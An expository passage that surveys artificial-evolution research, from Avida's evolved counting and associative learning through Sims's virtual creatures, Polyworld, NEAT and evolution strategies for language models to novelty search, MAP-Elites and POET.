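The first task was modelled on bacteria that swim towards food by following a chemical gradient. An organism can tell whether it is getting closer only by comparing the current reading with the previous one. In one version of the experiment, the sensing instruction supplied both readings. In the other, it supplied only the current one, so the organism had to store the previous reading itself. Organisms did evolve this rudimentary one-step memory, but the lack of built-in memory was clearly an obstacle.

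Grabowski then had organisms follow winding paths of food, each on its own grid. She and her colleagues had to add instructions for moving, turning and sensing to the language. In the simplest version, each turn had a signal for left or right, and the meanings of the signals never changed, so a fixed reflex was enough. At the end, the most common organisms in the 50 populations scored about 0.6 on average, where 1 means completing the path without a misstep.

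A harder version required one bit of memory. Only the first turn on each path indicated a direction, and every later turn had a signal that meant "same way as before". Populations did about as well on these paths as on the simple ones. The best organism had two movement loops, one used mainly on right-turning paths and the other only on left-turning ones. The first turn determined which loop it ran from then on, so it remembered the direction without storing it as a number. In a third version the direction changed at unpredictable points, so organisms had to keep updating what they had stored, and some evolved to do this too.

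One organism unexpectedly evolved to measure distance. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) reports that it evolved in one of 50 populations on paths that turned in only one direction. Organisms cannot see ahead, so the researchers thought they could find the end of a path only by stepping off it. Each new cell of the path doubled an organism's bonus, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling. On right-turning paths, this organism avoided stepping off the end by counting its steps, turning round before it got there and retracing its route while it finished copying itself.

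The counter is a loop that adds 1 to a register with every step and stops when the register reaches 128. The number 128 comes from an instruction in the loop that reads its own position in the genome. That position happened to become 128 around generation 9,625, when a mutation inserted one instruction somewhere before the loop. Both right-turning paths used in the experiment had 127 steps after their third turn. Two key parts of the loop had evolved thousands of generations earlier. One brought no immediate advantage, and the other began with three simultaneous mutations that slightly reduced fitness.

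Grabowski and colleagues had not rewarded counting and did not expect it. Experimenters choose what to reward, but evolution may still find an unexpected way to earn it. The ability to count was very narrow, though. When the researchers lengthened one of the familiar right-turning paths, the organism turned back too early. On a longer unfamiliar path, it never got out of the loop and failed to reproduce.

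### Learning from a wrong turn

In all these experiments, the same number signalled a left turn in every generation, so a genome could encode its meaning. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) prevented this by assigning each organism two random numbers from 1 to 100, one to mark the left turns on its trail and one to mark the right turns. For example, 37 might mean left for a parent and right for its offspring. To do best, an organism had to try a turn, store the result and act on it the next time. This is associative learning, a change in behaviour that comes from linking a signal with a response through experience.

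The researchers again supplied instructions for sensing, turning and stepping forwards or backwards. They also supplied a single instruction that carried out all of reproduction, so organisms no longer needed copying code. The ancestor consisted of that instruction and a string of blanks. To score an organism, the researchers subtracted its steps off the trail from the number of new trail cells it visited, then divided the result by the length of the trail. This score determined how fast its offspring ran.

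There were four environments, which differed in how predictable the start of the trail was, with 50 populations in each. The results show how many populations ended with organisms that could complete the trail, and how they did it:

| Start of the trail | Completed the trail | By learning | By error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn always left, second always right | 13 | 5 | 7 |
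| Direction predictable from the number of cells before the first turn | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Unpredictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another population in the second environment combined error recovery with a memorised route. An organism that uses error recovery always turns the same way at a signal. If that takes it off the trail, it steps back and turns the other way. It repeats this mistake at every such turn, but it can still follow any trail.

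Learning would have helped in the unpredictable environment too, since the signals varied from one organism to the next in the same way. But no organism there got past the first turn, and none scored above 4%. The predictable starts had allowed organisms to first evolve simple reflexes, such as moving, reading a signal and backing away from an empty cell, which learning could then use. As with EQU, rewarding the final ability was not enough to make it evolve.

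Pontes and colleagues traced one lineage in which a single mutation turned error recovery into learning and raised the score from 81% to 98%. After the mutation, the organism stored the signal that had misled it. The code for storing it had been in the genome for many generations but had been useless until then.

Learning evolved in only 7% of the populations with predictable starts. The researchers explain this mainly by the fact that error recovery was already good enough. It typically scored about 80%, while learning scored 97% or more, but a simple program that makes more mistakes can still outcompete a more accurate one if it runs faster. Learning also depended on parts that gave no benefit on their own when they appeared, so a lineage needed some luck to have them. In a follow-up, the researchers reduced each organism's memory from 26 numbers to two, the fewest that the task required,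 and learning was no rarer, so a shortage of memory does not seem to have been the reason.

Most of the learners could learn only once, and many of them only on trails that started in the familiar way. The researchers therefore ran another 900 populations in which the two turn signals swapped meanings 85% of the way along the trail. Eighteen populations evolved some ability to relearn after a swap, and ten of those could relearn any number of times, although their ancestors had never experienced more than one swap in a lifetime. This is one of the few cases in Avida where an evolved ability went beyond what the environment required. In environments where the signals never swapped, some lineages that had been able to relearn evolved to learn only once.

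Ferguson and Ofria (2023) call associative learning a "rare yet evolvable trait" in Avida, and used it to study how earlier mutations make later ones possible. It is the closest these experiments have come to general intelligence, but it is not very close, because the organisms learned only which of two numbers meant left and would not have benefited from learning anything else.

Pontes and colleagues describe evolution in their experiments as open-ended because Avida's language can in principle express any algorithm and organisms found many different solutions. This is a weaker sense of the term than one that requires evolution to keep producing new kinds of adaptation. The trail had a maximum score, and the best organisms came within about 1% of it. To evolve more advanced learning, such as learning rules, the researchers propose adding more kinds of signal, more tasks and more intricate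 trails. The language would not need to become more powerful, but somebody would have to design an environment that rewarded the new ability and easier abilities along the way.

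## Evolving bodies and neural networks

Avida's programs could follow a trail only after researchers had added instructions for stepping, turning and sensing. Other researchers started with something closer to an animal, a simulated body controlled by a neural network. A neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths, called weights. A small change to a weight usually changes behaviour only slightly, whereas a small change to a program often breaks it.

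### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks that could swim, walk and jump in a simulated three-dimensional world. He evolved both their bodies and their controllers instead of designing them.

The genotype (the inherited description) is a graph, a set of nodes joined by connections. Each node specifies the dimensions of one kind of block, the joint that attaches it to the previous block, and the neurons inside it. Each connection specifies where to attach the next block, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. To build a creature, the system starts at a root node and follows the connections, adding a block whenever it reaches a node. A node may connect to itself, up to a set number of repeats, or connect twice to another node. For example, a body node that repeats four times and connects twice to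 a leg node, once in mirror image, produces four body segments with eight legs. One mutation to the leg node can lengthen all eight legs. This is an indirect encoding, meaning that the genotype describes how to build the body instead of listing each part.

Copying a block also copies its neurons, so every leg gets its own control circuit. Sensors measure joint angles, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. Each neuron calculates one of 23 functions, some of which produce a regular wave without any input. The outputs become forces at the joints, and the maximum force depends on the thickness of the blocks, as it does with real muscles.

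Sims gave each creature about ten seconds of simulated time and scored it on one measure, such as swimming speed or jump height. A typical population had 300 members. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the remaining places, with some offspring combining the graphs of two parents. Sims had to prevent creatures from exploiting the scoring. On land, for example, a tall creature could gain speed just by falling over, so he let each body collapse and come to rest before the test began. He also warned that creatures would inevitably evolve to exploit any error in the simulated physics that added energy.

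Many of the swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, but some runs produced long, many-jointed creatures that wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms, and others rocked forwards by waving an appendage in the air. When Sims rewarded swimming or walking towards a light, some creatures evolved fins that steered them towards it.

He also held contests in which two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If their final distances from the cube are d₁ and d₂, the first creature's score is

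f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second's is 2 − f₁. A creature that ends one unit away when its opponent is three units away therefore scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. Moving closer to the cube raises the score, and so does pushing the opponent away. In most runs, two separately breeding species competed, and each creature faced the best member of the other species from the previous generation.

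This is biotic selection within a game that Sims designed, since the value of a strategy depends on what the other species does. Some creatures evolved to push the opponent away, and others to cover the cube or knock it aside with one arm and catch it with the other. In some runs, the two species took the lead from each other many times as each evolved a response to its rival. In another, one species found a good strategy early and its rival never caught up. Most creatures did much the same thing whatever their opponent did, but a few could follow the cube wherever it went. Sims suspected that a species could adapt over generations more easily than it could evolve individuals that adapted during a contest. He thought competition among many species might produce such individuals, because one creature would have to beat many different strategies.

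### Why the creatures still look impressive

Taylor attributes the beauty of the movements as much to the simulated physics as to the evolved controllers. When a paddle pushes against simulated water, the body turns as a real one would, so the controller has to produce only part of what a viewer sees. The encoding also helps by producing mirrored limbs and repeated segments, which look like anatomy. A snake's motion needs little more than a wave passing along similar segments.

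Sims also published only the most successful creatures from many separate evolutions, each lasting 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures involves at most 30,000 tests of ten seconds each, or about three and a half days of simulated life. This took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. The method produced working bodies with very little evolution, which is a point in its favour. But the score for each task measured only how well a creature did that task, and nothing in the set-up rewarded a swimmer for learning or solving a new problem.

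Sims thought his examples suggested that it might be easier to evolve intelligent behaviour than to design it. Within a few years, several groups, including Taylor and Massey in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, had reproduced his results on ordinary PCs. Attempts to let such creatures evolve freely, without scoring, have achieved less. According to Taylor, the computing the simulations needed limited populations to a couple of hundred creatures, and the results were fairly restricted. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, an account of a later project, reports that simulating physics took more than 95% of the computing in Sims's system.

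### Polyworld

Polyworld's agents have much simpler bodies than Sims's creatures, but they have to find food and mates to leave descendants. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, described Polyworld in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994). One of his three aims was to explore artificial life as a path towards artificial intelligence, which few builders of such worlds had attempted.

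The agents live on a flat plane with patches of food and, in some runs, barriers. The system draws the scene from each agent's point of view and feeds the coloured pixels to its neural network. The network controls seven actions: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, brightening part of the body and changing the width of the field of view. Actions use energy, which an agent replaces by eating food or other agents. If two agents overlap and both try to mate, they produce offspring with a mixture of their genes.

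Some genes determine bodily traits such as size and strength. Others specify how many groups of neurons the network has, how densely the groups connect, and how quickly the connections learn. They do not list individual connections, so this is also an indirect encoding. A built-in Hebbian learning rule strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active at the same time. Polyworld's agents therefore start with a form of learning, while Avida's organisms had to evolve it, but Polyworld's agents must still evolve ways to use it.

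Polyworld uses a fitness function (a scoring rule that chooses the parents) only until its population can sustain itself. Yaeger included one because random agents usually die out. If numbers fell too low, the system bred new agents from those with the best scores for eating, mating, moving and living long. Some runs never became self-sustaining, and he counted them as failures.

Successful populations often found simple solutions. In an early world whose edges wrapped around, agents ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Others stayed close to their relatives, mating with them, killing them and eating them. At the time, parents did not have to give their offspring any of their own energy, so each birth created free food. After Yaeger fixed this, the behaviour became rare. It still appeared occasionally when he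 also removed the food that dead agents left behind, so he concluded that its main benefit was a ready supply of mates.

More complex behaviour appeared later. Some agents ran from an attacker or fought back, and some slowed down when they reached food. In the last simulation Yaeger described, agents circled food while eating and followed one another in small swarms. He had not programmed any of these behaviours, which required agents to connect vision with movement. But Taylor points out that every interaction in Polyworld has to be built from the same short list of actions. An agent could evolve better ways of finding food, but it couldn't build a trap or store food for later.

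### Selection compared with drift

*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) later tested whether natural selection was making the agents' brains more complex, by comparing ten normal runs with ten in which behaviour had no influence on which agents survived or reproduced. The comparison was needed because Polyworld starts with very simple brains, so random change is likely to make them more complex even if selection has no effect.

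In a normal run, the system recorded the time of every birth and death. It then repeated the run from the same starting conditions, but killed a random agent at each recorded time of death and bred two random agents at each recorded time of birth. The two runs therefore had identical population sizes and similar amounts of mutation, but only the first had natural selection, so the second shows what random genetic drift does by itself.

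Yaeger measured complexity from the activity of each agent's neurons over its whole life:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, a measure in bits of how varied its activity is. The terms in the sum are the entropy that remains in each neuron once the activity of all the others is known. Three neurons that can each be on or off, half the time each, show how it works:

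| Three neurons | Entropy of the whole | Left in each neuron, given the others | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| All copies of one another | 1 bit | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Two independent, the third on when exactly one of them is on | 2 bits | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Random activity scores zero, and so would a network that never changed. Networks score high when their neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

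Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations, with between 90 and 300 agents. The first agents could not sustain their numbers without evolving. For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster under selection than under drift. Complexity under selection then levelled off, and the drifting populations caught up at about step 7,000. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) reports that complexity stayed significantly higher under drift from about step 8,000 to the end, with an average of 0.33 compared with 0.275 under selection.

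Selection had stopped favouring more complex brains because the existing ones were good enough. By about step 4,000, most agents lived in the two food patches, in proportion to the amount of food in each, and this changed little after step 7,000. From then on, most mutations that altered the brain made an agent worse at feeding or finding mates, so selection removed them. Under drift alone, these mutations were not selected against, and brains grew more complex until the genes were fully randomised, but the agents never learned to gather where the food was.

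In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity left its plateau after step 20,000 and rose to about the level of the drifting populations. Yaeger and colleagues thought that a better behaviour had appeared and spread in these runs, and that more of the ten might have made the same jump with more time.

Neurons and connections used no energy in these runs, so the energy demands of a larger brain did not cause the plateau. The genome could also encode more complex brains than natural selection produced. When Yaeger used complexity itself as the fitness function, it rose to about 0.9, more than three times the level under natural selection. Most of these agents at first spun in tight circles and ignored food. Their behaviour later became more varied, but they still did not look for food. Selecting for this measure would therefore not have produced intelligence, because the complicated brains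 that evolved were useless to the agents.

These results suggest that the agents' brains stopped growing more complex because added complexity no longer gave them an advantage in their world. They do not show that evolution would have found a more intelligent brain if one had been advantageous, since a genome can encode complex networks that no series of useful steps leads to. Yaeger and colleagues expected a richer world with more niches to produce more complex brains, but they had not tested this.

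The evolution of bodies provides some evidence for their expectation. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, selected virtual creatures for movement and found that their bodies became more complex than expected by chance. When they penalized complexity, more complex bodies evolved in complex environments than in a simple one. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved the brains of simple organisms that had to cross a maze quickly. The minimum brain complexity they found at each level of fitness increased with fitness. This fits Yaeger's results, because a task can require a certain amount of complexity without favouring more.

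In *Evolution and Complexity*, Miconi (2008) argues that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend, a by-product of life spreading out from simple beginnings. Polyworld's runs cover little more than one species in one niche, so they don't refute this. Yaeger and colleagues acknowledge that selection could push individual species in different directions while complexity across all of life grows passively. If so, complex brains may depend on having many lineages, most of which never evolve them, and a world with 300 agents has room for very few lineages.

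### Growing a neural network with NEAT

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to find the weights or structure of neural networks. Most work in this area uses a fitness function but does not simulate an ecology. It can produce useful behaviour quickly. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe robots with simple networks that evolved within a few hundred generations to avoid collisions, find their way home, hunt or escape, and cooperate.

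Researchers can fix the structure of a network and evolve only its weights, but then they have to know how large it should be. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves the structure as well. It starts with the smallest possible networks, whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations then change weights, add a connection between two existing neurons, or add a neuron in the middle of an existing connection. When NEAT adds a neuron, it disables the old connection, gives the new connection into the neuron a weight of 1, and gives the one out of it the old connection's weight. The network's behaviour changes little at first, so the new neuron has a chance to become useful.

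Networks that grow as they evolve are hard to recombine, because two parents may have different structures, or do the same job with their neurons in a different order. NEAT solves this with historical markings: each new connection gets a number when it first appears, and inherited copies keep that number. The program can then match the parents' connections by number, without working out what any part of the network does. Suppose two parents share connections 1 to 4, while the fitter parent also has 6 and the other has 5 and 7. The offspring takes each of connections 1 to 4 from either parent at random. It also inherits 6, but not 5 or 7, because NEAT takes unmatched connections from the fitter parent.

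A new structure usually performs worse than established ones until evolution has adjusted its weights, so NEAT groups similar networks into species. It measures the distance between two networks as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where *D* counts unmatched connections within the range of the other parent's numbers, *E* counts those beyond that range, *N* is the number of connections in the larger network, and *W* is the average difference between the weights of matching connections. The constants *c* determine how much each part matters. Networks whose distance is below a threshold belong to the same species.

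NEAT then divides each network's score by the size of its species. If a species has 50 members that each score 10, each has an adjusted score of 0.2. In a new species of five members that each score 4, the adjusted score is 0.8, so the new species can grow even though its networks have lower raw scores. This protects possible stepping stones (intermediate forms that could lead to better ones) for a while. But the fitness function still determines what counts as better, and once a network has mastered the task, selection no longer favors making it larger.

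NEAT's genotype also lists every connection, which becomes a problem for large networks. Hannun cites early experiments in which indirect encodings solved harder problems than direct encodings did, and much faster. In 2021 he judged that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning, where researchers mostly tuned their designs by hand or with other search methods.

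### Estimating a gradient from mutations

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers. In the version researchers now use on large networks, the structure is fixed and each generation has only one parent. The system makes many mutated copies of the parent, scores them, and moves the parent towards the mutations that scored well.

Let θ be the parent's list of weights and *F* the score. Each mutant adds a list of random numbers ε, drawn from a bell curve around zero and multiplied by a small step size σ. With *n* mutants, the strategy calculates

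g = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σε) ε

and then moves θ a short way in the direction of *g*. This is an estimate of the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the score would change if each weight increased slightly. If the score is nearly a straight line over such small distances, each mutant's score is the parent's score plus σ times the slope in the direction of its mutation. Multiplying by ε and averaging cancels the parent's score and leaves the gradient.

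A network with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose the score is 10 − (θ₁ − 3)² − (θ₂ − 1)², which the strategy can measure but whose formula it doesn't know. The parent is at (1, 2) and scores 5. With σ = 0.5 and four mutations chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the results are:

| Mutation ε | Mutant's weights | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) | 5.5 | (5.5, 5.5) |
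| (−1, −1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | (−3.5, −3.5) |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 7.5 | (7.5, −7.5) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | (−1.5, 1.5) |

The last column adds up to (8, −4). Dividing by nσ, which is 2, gives a gradient of (4, −2), so the first weight should rise and the second should fall. Moving the parent by a tenth of this takes it to (1.4, 1.8) and raises its score from 5 to 6.8.

The gradient estimate is exactly right here because the four mutations balance one another. Random mutations would not balance, so the estimate would be noisy. This procedure also differs considerably from natural evolution because it merges all the mutants into one parent, leaving no separate lineages in which different stepping stones could survive.

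### The cost of learning from one score

Deep learning usually finds the gradient by backpropagation, which runs the network once, compares its output with the target, and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. For a network with a million weights, this produces a million slopes with about as much computation as running the network a few times, while a trial in an evolution strategy produces one number.

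In the example above, the first two mutants scored 5.5 and 3.5. This shows that the score rises if both weights increase together, but not which weight is responsible. The two slopes must add up to 2, which fits the true answer of (4, −2) but also (1, 1) or (−10, 12). Telling these apart took a second pair of mutants, and every additional weight adds another unknown.

The cost is easiest to calculate when the score changes along a straight line and the parent's own score has been subtracted. If the network has *d* weights and the strategy tests *n* random mutants, then

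expected squared error of g = (d + 1)/n × squared length of the true gradient

*n* must be about *d* + 1 for the error to be no larger than the gradient itself. A network with a million weights would need about a million trials for one estimate that accurate. A strategy can use worse estimates if it takes smaller steps, but then it needs more steps. Vemula and colleagues found in 2019 that the total number of trials needed to search this way grows with the square of the number of weights.

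Evolution has an advantage over backpropagation because it needs only a score. Backpropagation needs a chain of calculable slopes from each weight to the result, which a lifetime of foraging in Polyworld or a collision between two of Sims's creatures doesn't readily provide. Adding a neuron has no slope either. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, avoids part of this problem by varying the network's actions instead of its weights, then using backpropagation to make successful actions more likely. In the same analysis, the amount of training it needed did not depend on the number of weights but grew steeply with the delay before a reward, so evolution strategies can be competitive when rewards come late.

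The calculation applies only if all the weights matter about equally. If the score depends on just a few combinations of weights, most of the noise doesn't affect it, and far fewer trials may be enough.

### From game-playing networks to language models

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI first scaled evolution strategies up to deep neural networks, and the method matched reinforcement learning on control tasks and games. That year, researchers at Uber used a simpler genetic algorithm, with mutation but no recombination, to evolve networks with up to about four million weights. In another 2017 study, an evolution strategy trained an image network with around three million weights and came close to ordinary gradient descent when the population was large enough. Qiu, Gan and colleagues note in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that such work typically needed populations of 10,000 or more.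 The method seemed hopeless for large language models, which are trained to predict text and have billions of weights.

Qiu and colleagues tried it anyway, on models that had already been trained. They used the update described above, with scores rescaled to have the same average and spread in every generation, and only 30 mutants at a time. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the seven models, alongside the best result from two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO:

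| Model (billions of weights) | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best with every model. It used the same settings each time, whereas the researchers searched a small grid of settings for each reinforcement learning run. But they tested only one kind of arithmetic puzzle, and a wider search might have helped the other methods. Judging by its title, *Matching accuracy, different geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan's 2026 comparison with GRPO appears to have found the two methods equally accurate.

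The success with only 30 mutants is surprising, because for a model with eight billion weights the error formula predicts noise about 16,000 times as large as the gradient. The models probably already had most of the abilities they needed, so many different small changes to their weights could improve their answers. If so, the search needed so few mutants because backpropagation had already trained the models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the evolution strategy only adjusted the result.

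Evolution strategies can also train a small language model from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that reduces the computing resources needed for mutations by building each large table of random changes from much smaller ones. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the simplest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The paper used EGGROLL to train a six-layer network to predict the next character of a text. All the network's weights were stored as 8-bit whole numbers, which suits a method that doesn't need backpropagation. Large populations were essential, and a population of two did much worse on the same data. A follow-up paper, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), aims to explain and improve the method.

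This network had no earlier training, so its abilities came from the evolution strategy. But it learned by predicting text that people had written, which already contained the products of human intelligence. Agents in Polyworld had no such examples to copy.

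## Searching for novelty, generating environments and using language models to propose changes

In Avida, no population evolved the hardest logic function when only that function earned a reward, because nothing rewarded the intermediate steps. Giving partial credit for getting closer to a goal can also fail, if the route to the goal first leads away from it.

### A maze with a dead end near the goal

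Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this with simulated robots in mazes. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they used NEAT to evolve the neural networks that steered the robots, and compared two ways of choosing parents. One, objective search, scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. In the harder maze, robots could score well by driving into a dead end near the goal, while the real route first took them far away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive.

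Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. Its score is the mean distance between a robot's behaviour and the most similar behaviours so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here *x* describes the robot's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are its *k* nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours. In the maze, the behaviour is the point where the robot stopped.

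Suppose the goal is at (5, 10), and three earlier robots stopped in the dead end at (5, 5), (5, 6) and (5, 7). A new robot that stops at (5, 8) is 2 units from the goal, but with *k* = 3 its novelty is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Another robot that stops at (5, 1) is 9 units from the goal, but its novelty is (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5. Objective search would select the first robot, while novelty search would select the second. As more robots stop in the dead end, the novelty of stopping there falls, so the population spreads through the rest of the maze.

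In the harder maze, novelty search found a way to the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while objective search, which rewards closeness to the goal, did so in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so objective search was no better than having no guidance.

Novelty search can also produce skills that nobody selected for. Stanley, Lehman and Soros report in their O'Reilly essay that it evolved two-legged robots that walked better on average than those from a search for the best walkers. There are only a few ways to fall over immediately, so a robot soon has to stay upright to do anything new. Novelty search works less well when being different is easy. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, robots could be novel just by wandering off, and novelty search did hardly better than objective-based search.

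### MAP-Elites and its grid of behaviours

Pure novelty search gives a robot no credit for doing something well. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, looks for the best version of each kind of behaviour:

1. The researcher picks a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. The program tests some random candidates and places each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
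3. It then picks an occupant at random, mutates it and tests the offspring.
4. The offspring takes the cell that matches its own behaviour if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used this method to evolve gaits for a six-legged robot. The features were the proportions of time each foot spent on the ground, with five levels per foot, which gives 5⁶ or 15,625 cells. When the researchers damaged a leg, the robot tried gaits from the grid and usually found a working one within two minutes.

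In MAP-Elites, an offspring can land in a cell far from its parent's, so a mediocre version of one gait can lead to an excellent version of another. This makes the algorithm good at keeping stepping stones. But the researcher fixes the grid at the start, and once its cells are full, evolution can only improve the solutions in them.

Novelty search is still in use. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a population of small worlds, each with several neural networks competing for territory on a grid. Left alone, such worlds often freeze, turn into noise or are taken over by a single network. The researchers scored each world on its distance from its eight nearest neighbours in an archive, and on how different it looked from the other current worlds. They regularly replaced the lowest-scoring worlds with altered copies of the best. This produced moving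 structures with stable boundaries, and clusters of cells that colonised distant territory by sending out smaller clusters.

These patterns are striking, but every network still has the same objective, to occupy more cells. The method also has an option to empty the archive when it holds too many past behaviours, after which old behaviours can count as new again.

### POET: evolving the problems as well

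Stanley, Lehman and Soros expected all searches of this kind to stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk or places to go in a maze. Natural evolution avoids this because its solutions create new problems and opportunities, as when the evolution of trees made giraffes possible.

An early attempt to imitate this, minimal criterion coevolution, evolves mazes together with the robots that solve them. A maze may reproduce if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze. The mazes become more complex over time. In the O'Reilly essay's thought experiment, the system runs for a billion years and produces mazes the size of the solar system, along with robots that can solve them. The essay leaves open whether this would be open-ended in the fullest sense.

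POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, adds training to this scheme. It evolves obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own neural network, with about 2,800 weights, to control the walker's hips and knees. A run starts with flat ground and one random network, then repeats three operations:

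1. **Creating courses.** The program mutates courses on which the walker already scores at least 200. It tests each new course with a copy of the parent course's network, and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
2. **Training.** An evolution strategy improves each network on its own course. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.
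3. **Transfer.** The program periodically tries each network on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident network, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of it takes over.

In one run, the walker on flat ground shuffled along without fully standing up, and nothing about the course would have forced it to stand. A copy of its network moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the improved network transferred back to the flat course. After equal training there, the upright walker scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one.

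Without transfer, POET solved none of the courses that Wang and colleagues classed as extremely challenging. These had gaps at least twice as wide as those in a standard benchmark, stumps at least 1.2 times as high and ground at least 4.5 times as rough.

### Training directly on the hardest courses

To test whether the hardest courses really required this roundabout process, Wang and colleagues used the same evolution strategy to train new networks from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Falling subtracted 100 points, so the walkers learned to move forward until they reached a dangerous obstacle and then stand still. This protected their score but, like the dead end in the maze, did not lead to a solution.

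A second control started with flat ground and enlarged the obstacles step by step until they matched the target. It often solved the easiest group of courses but fell well short of solving the harder ones. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET used on the target course and its ancestors.

The comparison somewhat favours POET, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a particular course chosen in advance. The budget also left out POET's training on courses outside the target's ancestry, although nobody could have known beforehand which courses would be useful. The experiment is still good evidence that a single planned path can miss solutions that a branching search finds.

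### Enhanced POET and the count of new courses

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width. Each number had a maximum, so POET was bound to run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the ground height there. NEAT can keep adding neurons to this network, so in theory the network can produce any landscape.

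This meant that the researchers could no longer compare courses by their stumps and gaps. They instead ranked all the walkers, past and present, by their performance on each course. If a new course changes the ranking, it probably demands a different skill. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but can step over stumps. With three walkers and invented scores, the method works like this:

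| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C | Ranks, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 290 | 270 | 240 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Slightly rough | 260 | 230 | 200 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 110 | 220 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The distance between the flat and slightly rough courses is zero, even though every walker scores lower on rough ground. The distance between the flat course and the one with stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. The program averages the distances from a course to its five nearest neighbours, which applies novelty search to problems instead of solutions.

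Enhanced POET also made transfer between environments stricter. In the original version, about half of all attempts to replace an environment's network with one from another environment succeeded. Many of these replacements were false positives caused by noisy scores, though the high rate had seemed to show how useful transfer was. The new version required the incoming network to beat the best of the current network's five most recent scores, and the success rate fell to about 22%. It reached the same range of difficulty with a fifth less computation.

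Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that the system created and eventually solved. A course counted only if it was also neither too easy nor too hard when they tested it against every walker from the run so far. The original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose in almost a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. Those 60,000 iterations took 12 days on 750 processor cores.

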